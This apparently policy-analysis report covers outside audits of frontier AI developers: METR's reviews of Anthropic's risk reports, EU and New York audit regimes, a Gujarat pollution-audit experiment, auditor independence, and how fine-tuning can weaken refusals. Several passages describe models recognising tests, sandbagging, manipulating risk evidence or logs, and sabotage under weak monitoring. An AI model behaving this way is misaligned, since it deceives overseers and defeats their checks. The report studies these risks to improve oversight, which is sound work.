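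### Models that recognise a test

An infusion pump works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model might behave differently if it recognises a question from its training data or works out from the setting that someone is testing it. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does badly on a test, for example to avoid reaching a safety threshold. In its policy, Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", which is one reason the company won't guarantee that it can always show its models are unlikely to commit serious sabotage.

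A reassuring result from a behavioural test is much weaker evidence than an alarming one. If a model breaks into a well-protected computer during a test, the auditor knows it has that ability. If the model fails, it may lack the ability or have held back, or the tester may have given it poor instructions or tools.

Brundage and colleagues recommend several precautions. Auditors should write their own questions, and the company should agree not to read them or train on them without permission. Auditors can add distinctive text to the questions to check later whether a model was trained on them. They should also test a version of the model without its trained refusals, to see what it could do if those failed. The tests should resemble real use. If auditors have access to the model's internal workings, they can also look for signs that it is performing below its ability.

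These precautions would help, but a model that hides an ability well could still pass. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AI was at least a few months away from being able to scheme in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. That minimum has passed, so auditors should plan for the possibility.

A compliance auditor has less to worry about, because they can check whether staff ran a test on time without trusting the model's answers. But they do have to trust the records, which AI agents increasingly help to produce. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates a stage at which AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might manipulate the evidence. Auditors should therefore prefer logs that the developer's AI agents can't edit.

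### How far a compliance audit can help

Supporters of compliance audits can accept all this and still argue that it is worth knowing whether a company follows its procedures. Hospital surveyors check whether a surgical team confirms that it has the right patient and the right hip. They can't tell whether the operation will succeed, but they can help prevent a disastrous, avoidable mistake. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a developer skipped a test for weapons-related capabilities to meet a launch date can report a real problem without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Adequacy reviewers need this information too, because a safety argument that relies on classifiers fails if the classifiers were switched off.

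This reply is convincing, but it supports only a narrow conclusion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on their commitments to outside audits. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, came first with 90% for promising annual audits of compliance and outside expert advice on its assessments. Anthropic scored 75% and OpenAI 50%, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10%. The scores predate the White House accord. Even for Anthropic, the assessment notes that a review of procedural compliance doesn't show whether the company's controls work.

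A reader who sees that a company "complied with its safety protocol" could easily conclude that its models are safe. Homewood and colleagues warn of a false sense of security when an auditor wrongly passes a company. A correct pass could have the same effect if the protocol is weak. Auditors could reduce the risk by stating prominently that they did not assess whether the protocol is good enough.

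### Secrets and security

An auditor may see how a company stores its weights, where its defences are weak and what it plans to release. A careless auditor could leak this information, and a thief could steal it from the auditor's computer. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. The count covers suppliers of all kinds, so it doesn't show that auditors are especially dangerous, but developers have good reason to be careful.

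Most of the proposed remedies are ordinary. The company can vet the auditors, log each file they open and give each auditor only what their part of the work requires. Auditors can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room or on a company laptop. Brundage and colleagues also suggest dividing the secrets among several auditors, which limits the damage from any one leak. But an auditor who sees only part of the evidence may miss a problem that spans several departments, so the lead auditor has to see enough to put the findings together.

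The more technical remedies are less mature. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer where an auditor can test a model without seeing its weights and without the company seeing the questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, a non-profit, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Researchers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique that would let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else. These proofs still take too much computing to be practical at scale.

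Companies also want to keep the findings private. According to Le Fil IA, OpenAI removed large parts of METR and Redwood's 61-page report, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how serious the problems were. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the auditor could write the public summary, while governments and major customers receive more detail under confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues would have an arbitrator settle disputes over what to remove.

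Under Anthropic's policy, outsiders who formally review a Risk Report read an almost complete version. They publicly evaluate the redactions and state whether what was removed bears on any disagreement they have with Anthropic. Compliance auditors could do the same without revealing secrets.

### Staff who keep quiet

Employees who know that a colleague skipped a test may not tell the auditor, because they may fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything. They may also own shares that will be worth more if a release goes ahead. Some will worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, and company lawyers may worry that a written admission could help someone sue for negligence. If staff expect auditors to read their messages, they may move awkward conversations to channels that leave no record.

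Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and strong protection for whistleblowers. Managers should also tell staff clearly what they may share with the auditor. These steps are sensible, but anonymity is hard to provide in a small team. If only three engineers maintain a classifier, their manager can probably guess which of them mentioned the nine-day gap. The auditor can protect them by interviewing many people, including some who have nothing to report, and by finding a log that shows the same gap.

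Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for breaches. This could backfire, because if a team loses its bonus when an auditor finds a problem, everyone on the team has a reason to hide problems. Rewarding people who report problems early would be safer.

Auditors can also test a company's own reporting system. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients, and must update its board on these reports every quarter, whether or not it finds them justified. An auditor can follow a few reports from the first message to the board update. If there were no reports all year, the auditor should ask staff in private whether they know the system exists and would trust it.

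## What have outside reviews of AI developers and algorithms found so far?

The best public record of outsiders checking a frontier developer comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. These are mostly adequacy reviews, because METR judged whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, not whether staff followed the company's protocol. There is almost no public record of compliance audits of AI developers. Better evidence about compliance audits comes from two laws on other kinds of algorithm, one in the European Union and one in New York City.

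### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

Anthropic's Risk Report for August 2026 covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Model 2, which only its staff could use. One section is about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. A misaligned model with access to important systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

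Anthropic builds its case from eight claims. The most important are roughly these:

- The models probably can't do much harm without someone noticing.
- The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- If a model did attempt something catastrophic, Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

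Anthropic offers four arguments for the claim about severe hidden misalignment, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of how they behave. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by combining them.

That step is only reliable to the extent that the arguments are independent. If each one halves the odds that a model is secretly misaligned, four independent arguments would cut the odds to a sixteenth. But if a single flaw could explain all four results, such as models behaving well because they recognise a test, the odds fall only by about half. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its case, warning that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

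### METR's October review

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low. This was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

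METR's agreement is much weaker support than it sounds. The argument that risk is low because a model's abilities are limited gets weaker with each more capable model, and if Anthropic's methods can't detect a higher risk, the company may not notice when the argument no longer holds.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. METR changed some wording after the company's comments but none of its conclusions.

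Even with this limited access, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much without being able to know it.

Nearly all of this is an adequacy review. A compliance auditor would have used the same report to find controls to test. In an appendix, Anthropic describes how it monitors its own staff's use of its models. Automated systems look through what the models did, classifiers block some actions, and reviewers check proposed changes to its code. An auditor could ask for a list of every place where staff used Mythos 5 or Model 2 between February and July, then check the logs to see whether the monitoring was on in each. METR's reviewers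 couldn't have done that from a document.

### METR's other reviews

METR's first review of this kind was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, other internal material, written answers to questions and interviews with staff.

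In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was over the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, meaning how likely the tests were to detect a misaligned model. A clean result is much less reassuring when sensitivity is low. Suppose that, before testing, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result would cut that chance to about 1% if the tests catch nine in ten misaligned models, but only to about 7% if they catch three in ten.

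In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about models automating research and development. Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risk from this was very low, relying partly on a survey of how people inside the company used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

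That miscounted answer is a small error, but finding it is the nearest METR came to a financial auditor's re-performance.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It was persuaded by evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field. Using this later evidence was a sensible way to reach the right answer in May, but it could not have helped Anthropic in February, when the company had to decide whether to release the model.

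METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

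The table compares the reviews from 2026.

| Published | Subject | What METR could see | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | The report with five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Doubts about whether Anthropic's tests would detect misalignment |
| May | Automated research, as of February | The report and some non-public material | Risk very low, but the report's evidence didn't establish it |
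| October | Misalignment, as of July | The internal report only | Risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November | Automated research, as of July | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

The details of the March review's access come from METR's full review.

The November finding is partly about compliance, because a developer's duties under its protocol often depend on which thresholds its models have crossed. A reviewer needs deep access to check whether a model has crossed such a threshold. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before, and whether automation plausibly caused much of the change. If computing power and algorithms together used to make training nine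 times as effective each year, a doubled pace would mean about 81 times. To judge automation's role, a reviewer has to separate the effect of AI from that of extra staff and computing power, and a company keeps its staffing and computing figures secret.

For the same reason, nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep its secrets from helping rival developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who saw it might have reached a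 different conclusion.

In a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Redactions mattered less in this study. METR states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in cases it identifies.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing and verifying AI safety is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. METR's reviews support this view, since no log or test result could refute a claim that harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". But Cotra's objection is much weaker against a claim such as "we monitored all internal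 use of this model", which an auditor could check this year.

### The compliance reviews that developers promised

Anthropic has promised a roughly annual outside check of its procedures since October 2024, so it should have commissioned about two by now. In 2025, G42 promised yearly outside audits. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have published any results. Both may have commissioned reviews and kept them private, but customers can't use private reviews to check whether either company follows its protocol.

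A recent lapse at Anthropic suggests what such a review might catch. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that one of the company's classifier safeguards against chemical and biological weapons had had an unnoticed gap for eleven months. The company raised its past estimate of the risk as a result. METR's reviews of the report covered misalignment and automated research, not weapons. A test of operating effectiveness would check whether the classifier was covering everything it should, and an auditor who compared the system's logs with the company's description would have had a good chance of finding the gap.

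More outside review is on the way, though most of it looks like evaluation. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators with expertise in assessing what models can do and how tests go wrong. An adequacy review needs those skills, but checking a year of approval tickets takes different ones. The announcement doesn't replace the promised check of procedures.

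GovAI notes that Anthropic's safety policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in special cases. Most of METR's reviews have gone beyond this requirement, so Anthropic could stop them without breaking the policy.

### What an ISO 42001 certificate shows

Some developers can already show customers a certificate for how they manage AI. ISO 42001, an international standard published in 2023, applies the approach of ISO 13485, the standard for medical device makers, to organisations that build or use AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, the firm Desai runs, had certified it under ISO 42001.

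To be certified, a company must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It must also justify leaving out any of the controls listed in the standard. The certifier reads the documents, then visits or interviews staff to check that they follow the system. It normally returns each year and recertifies the company every three years.

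A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that a company has an organised way of managing AI risks and that an outsider has checked a sample of it. It isn't evidence that the company kept the promises in its safety protocol, unless those promises are part of the certified system and the auditor's sample included them. It also doesn't show that any model is safe. ISO 42001 sets no limit on how much help a model may give someone building a weapon, just as ISO 13485 doesn't specify the strength of a pacemaker wire. Customers should read the certificate's scope, because a company can certify the service it sells without including the research models its own staff use.

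### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly outside audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. The companies that run them constantly change their recommendation algorithms, so these audits are a useful precedent for auditing AI developers.

The auditor checks compliance with each of the company's legal duties, such as a platform's duties to tell users why it removed their posts and to keep a public archive of its advertisements. The auditor rates compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must obtain reasonable assurance. One negative rating makes the overall opinion negative, much as one material weakness does in an audit of financial controls. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises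 and answer questions. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company must explain within a month how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

Platforms must also assess the risks they pose to society, including to elections and children, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Auditing whether they have done this is close to an adequacy review.

Companies published most of the first reports in late November 2024. The Big Four accounting firms did much of the auditing. The auditors found that platforms met most of their duties but still gave several companies a negative overall opinion, so they were at least willing to fail their clients.

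On some duties, auditors issued a disclaimer, meaning they declined to reach a conclusion, particularly where the European Commission was already investigating the platform. Auditors have good reasons not to prejudge a regulator's case, but the public then gets no verdict on the duties where a breach seems most likely.

Critics have also objected to the standards used in the audits. The Act often uses words such as "reasonable" and "effective", and each platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to measure its own compliance. An auditor who accepts them may be reporting only that the company met a standard it wrote itself. Outside researchers can't easily tell how much this affected the audits, because they see the auditor's conclusions but little of the underlying evidence.

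In the second round of reports, in late 2025, auditors could follow up on the previous year's recommendations, which is probably the main benefit of repeating an audit. Repeating audits doesn't solve the problem of benchmarks, because a platform can correct every fault its auditor found and still use its own definition of an effective measure.

### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

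To calculate a group's impact ratio, the auditor divides the share of that group the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 200 of 800 women (25%), the women's impact ratio is 25 ÷ 30, or 0.83. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

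The ratio can also hide a problem at one employer, because the rules let employers rely on an audit that pools several employers' data. Suppose a tool selects 25% of men and 15% of women at one company, a ratio of 0.6. If the pool contains nine other companies of the same size where the tool selects 25% of both groups, the pooled ratio is 0.96.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for published audits from 391 employers and found 18. Only 13 of the employers had posted a notice for applicants.

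Wright and colleagues explain that nobody can tell whether the employers without published audits were breaking the law, because it applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether that is so. A company with no published audit may be violating the law, may use no such software, or may have decided that its recruiters don't rely on the score enough for the law to apply. They call this "null compliance". They also suggest that employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

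New York City has done little to check whether companies comply with its law on automated hiring tools. The New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city agency had received only two complaints in two years. When state auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls didn't reach the right agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

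That gap suggests that complaints are an unreliable way to enforce an audit law. Rejected applicants rarely know that software scored their applications, just as PIP's patients couldn't know what was in their implants.

### Access and firm conclusions

Reviewers with more access don't always reach firmer conclusions. A bias auditor in New York may see little more than a spreadsheet of applicants and scores, but can report a ratio to two decimal places because the city has defined the calculation. METR saw some of Anthropic's most closely guarded data in November and could say only that the models had plausibly crossed a threshold. Platform auditors have a legal right to the company's data. They reach firm conclusions on simple duties, such as keeping an advertising archive, but have to rely on the company's own benchmarks when the duty is to reduce a risk.

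For an AI developer's protocol, this means deep access is most useful to a compliance auditor when the promises are specific. A reviewer of the company's risk estimates needs at least as much access, and other experts could still reasonably dispute the reviewer's opinion. Such a review is still worth having, as METR's discovery about Anthropic's monitoring shows.

Illinois should have less trouble than New York City in working out who needs an audit, because its law applies based on revenue and computing power, while New York City's depends on how much a recruiter relies on a score. But developers can keep their computing figures private, so "null compliance" is possible in Illinois too. If a company near the threshold publishes no audit in 2028, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it broke the law.

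## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no market that worked differently. The Illinois law and the White House accord both follow this pattern.

This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, even without a bribe. An auditor who fails a client may lose next year's fee, and a reputation for strictness may put off other clients. Homewood and colleagues point out that small auditors can face more pressure, because one large client may provide much of their income. A $1 million audit would be a fifth of the revenue of a firm that earns $5 million a year, but a tiny fraction of Deloitte's.

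Auditors also have a reason to be honest, because a company gains little from the approval of an auditor nobody trusts. The firms that audit large online platforms in Europe have given several of their clients negative opinions. But an auditor's good reputation is useful evidence only if outsiders eventually find out which auditors were wrong, and much of the evidence about an AI developer is secret.

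### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million over four years. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. An Andersen partner who challenged Enron's managers risked losing $52 million a year in fees, though nobody can prove that these fees caused the bad audits.

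Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the PCAOB to oversee audit firms and banned auditors from selling their audit clients several other services, such as bookkeeping and designing accounting systems. The partner in charge of an audit must now hand over to a colleague after five years, and independent board members, not managers, hire the auditor.

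According to Duflo and colleagues, Congress did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, although three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of such a rule. Companies also still pay their own auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have needed a yearly outside audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

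The regulator's rules for auditors looked strict. It recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 factories a year and could disqualify auditors for false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

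In 2009, the researchers and the regulator randomly selected about half of 473 factories for a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
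- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old system, without warning those factories' auditors. The table compares the results. Its first two rows cover soot and dust from boiler chimneys, and "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

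| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of soot and dust readings were over the limit, while re-checks found that 59% were. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the 39% in the table shows that auditors were still making up some favorable readings.

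Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't be due to the new system attracting more honest firms.

The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the researchers' own research network, puts the fall at 28%. The fall was clear for water pollution but not statistically significant for air pollution. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

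The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties from an honest report. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's power over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for factories just over the limit.

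Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. They couldn't test its four parts separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but this is weaker evidence than that from the main experiment. The study lasted only two years, and the re-checkers might have started to collude with auditors over a longer period.

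Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, with factories paying a fixed price. The new rules also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

### Whether this would work for AI developers

A regulator could assign auditors to AI developers, but it probably shouldn't do so at random every year. An auditor might need months to learn how a developer's systems work, and each new auditor is another outsider with access to the developer's secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors have a lot to learn about each client. A regulator might appoint a team from a short list of qualified ones for three years, with no renewal. The developer could object to a team for a specific reason, such as its work for a rival.

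Re-checks would suit compliance audits well. Suppose an auditor reports the results of 100 tests of a developer's controls but made up ten of those results. A second team that repeats 20 of the tests, chosen at random, has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. The second team would need the original logs, so the developer would have to preserve them.

Re-checks are much less useful for adequacy reviews, because experts can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas two engineers taking readings from the same chimney should get similar results. Paying reviewers a bonus for matching the second opinion would encourage them to guess what their colleagues think.

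Honest reports may also change behaviour less than they did in Gujarat, where the regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. The fines in Illinois are small for a large AI developer, and the White House accord is voluntary.

### Who could do the work

Homewood and colleagues rated six types of private reviewer in 2025. The table shows three of their ratings and a likely threat to each type's independence.

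| Type | Knowledge of frontier AI | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to protect secrets | Threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | Other business with developers |
| Evaluation organisations, such as METR | High | Low | Medium | Need developers' permission to see their models and data |
| Security firms | Low | Medium | High | Other security work for the same client |
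| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Used to defending their clients' interests |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High | Advice to the same client |
| Specialist AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low | May depend on one large client |

Some of the ratings are probably out of date. METR has since gained relevant experience from its reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic, though it still has little experience testing controls.

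Some potential auditors already have business ties to AI developers that threaten their independence. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and Accenture, a consulting firm, partners with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. Google owns Mandiant, one of the security firms that Homewood and colleagues list, so Mandiant couldn't credibly audit Google or its competitors.

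Law firms are good at interviewing staff and gathering evidence. Homewood and colleagues also count legal privilege as an advantage, because it can protect what a law firm finds. This benefits the company, but it may also prevent the public from ever learning about a serious violation.

Government bodies don't need to win the developer's business, and they can have legal powers and secure facilities that private firms lack. But they are exposed to political pressure. The US government recently asked staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An administration that wants American companies to release models quickly might not welcome a critical report from its own staff.

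No type of auditor is strong on every criterion, which is a good argument for joint teams. An accounting firm could test whether safeguards stayed on all year, while an evaluation organisation judges whether the company ran its model tests properly. Homewood and colleagues suggest this pairing for developers that want more than a minimal review. The developer could hire each firm separately, hire them as a group, or hire one firm that brings in the others.

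The main risk of a joint audit is that each firm assumes another has checked something. One firm should therefore sign the overall conclusion and be responsible for any gaps. A joint team still has a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays all its members.

### Rules for keeping auditors independent

The simplest remedy is disclosure. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to reveal their financial relationships with developers. They also want standard contract terms, so that a developer can't shop around for an auditor who will agree to examine less. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't make the auditor less dependent on the client.

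Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. An auditor who hopes to work at OpenAI next year may not want to upset its managers now. Homewood and colleagues suggest that developers choose a reviewer who doesn't sell them other services, which would deal with part of the problem at Enron.

AI auditors could also borrow a limit on fees from accounting. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra checks if one listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, and normally requires the firm to resign after five. This would protect small audit firms from depending on one developer, but a firm-wide limit wouldn't have been triggered by Enron, whose $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Those fees mattered far more to the Houston partners who handled the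 account, so a better rule would also apply the limit to each office or partner.

Accreditation would limit audits to qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers, with extra endorsements for specialities, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Gujarat had already certified its auditors and threatened to disqualify those who cheated, without much success, so the inspections matter more than the certificate. The new body would also need protection from political interference, given what has happened to the PCAOB's board and budget.

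The most direct remedy is for someone other than the developer to pay. Brundage and colleagues say researchers should explore this urgently. A state could charge each large developer a fee and use the money to appoint auditors. Listed companies already fund the PCAOB in a similar way. Even at $2 million per audit, the fee would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, so cost is not a good reason for a large developer to refuse.

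Evidence from credit ratings also favours this approach. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

Changing who pays the auditor isn't enough to make it independent if the developer still controls access. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it relies on them for access to models and internal data. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, though it didn't. To be independent, an auditor needs income that doesn't depend on the developer and a legal right to see the evidence and publish a conclusion.

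### Finding enough independent experts

Strict rules could leave too few people to do the audits. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a developer, and many still own its shares. Brundage, for instance, used to work at OpenAI, and his institute's donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies. He discloses this and notes that no donor provides most of the money. A long cooling-off period is also a problem in this field, because someone who waits two years will return with experience of much older models.

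These reasons justify flexible rules, but the rules should still address the conflict. American accountants on an audit team can't own any shares in the client. AI auditors could follow the same rule, although shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Someone who can't sell their shares could still explain to the team how a classifier works, but take no part in deciding whether the developer passed. Owning shares in a rival should also rule someone out, since they could profit from a harsh report.

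The shortage of experts should matter less for compliance audits. Few people can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities, but far more can check a log of classifier changes against a list of approvals. A joint team could save its experts for the questions that need them.

Critics have also accused some evaluators of the opposite bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. People who share that worry might exaggerate the risk. METR doesn't fit this criticism well, because in its 2026 reviews of automated research and misalignment it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. Still, an auditor's beliefs can affect its judgement about risk, which is another reason to vary the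 reviewers.

### The auditors that developers have chosen

Desai complains that the White House accord doesn't define independence, so companies that signed it can use almost any auditor they like. Her example is a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then reviews them. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and to undergo independent quality reviews.

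Her firm, Schellman, sells AI assessments and could benefit from these rules. But without the rules, a developer could hire its own consultants as auditors and say it had kept its commitment.

As of early December, none of the six companies appears to have named its auditor, although Stan reports that they have agreed to hire one by the end of the month. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, but it doesn't appear to have chosen any of them as its auditor under the accord.

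## How does fine-tuning affect what an audit has checked?

When an auditor confirms that a model refuses to help with weapons, the finding applies only to the weights that were tested. Fine-tuning changes those weights, and the new version may handle everyday questions as well as before but also answer dangerous ones that the original refused. Even a careful audit of the original model's trained refusals therefore doesn't show that a fine-tuned version will refuse the same requests.

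What an auditor can do about this depends on who does the training.

| Who trains the model | Example | What the developer's auditor could see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | A company trains its model further to improve its coding | The new weights, the training data, the test results and the approvals |
| A customer using the developer's fine-tuning service | A hospital uploads patient letters and gets its own version, which stays on the developer's servers | The developer's records of the job and, usually, the new model |
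| Anyone with a copy of openly released weights | A student downloads a model and trains it at home | Only the versions that people choose to publish |

Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, warned in a policy brief that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, even though customers don't get the weights.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

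Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to make the answers in the new data more likely. If that data consists of helpful answers to harmless questions, nothing in it rewards the model for refusing, so fine-tuning can weaken refusals even if no one intends it.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, suggested that the model may lose its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with keeping it harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises later explanations. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Another is that refusals depend on a small share of the weights, which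 ordinary training can easily disturb. But Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, cite evidence that safety and ability can't be separated so neatly inside a model.

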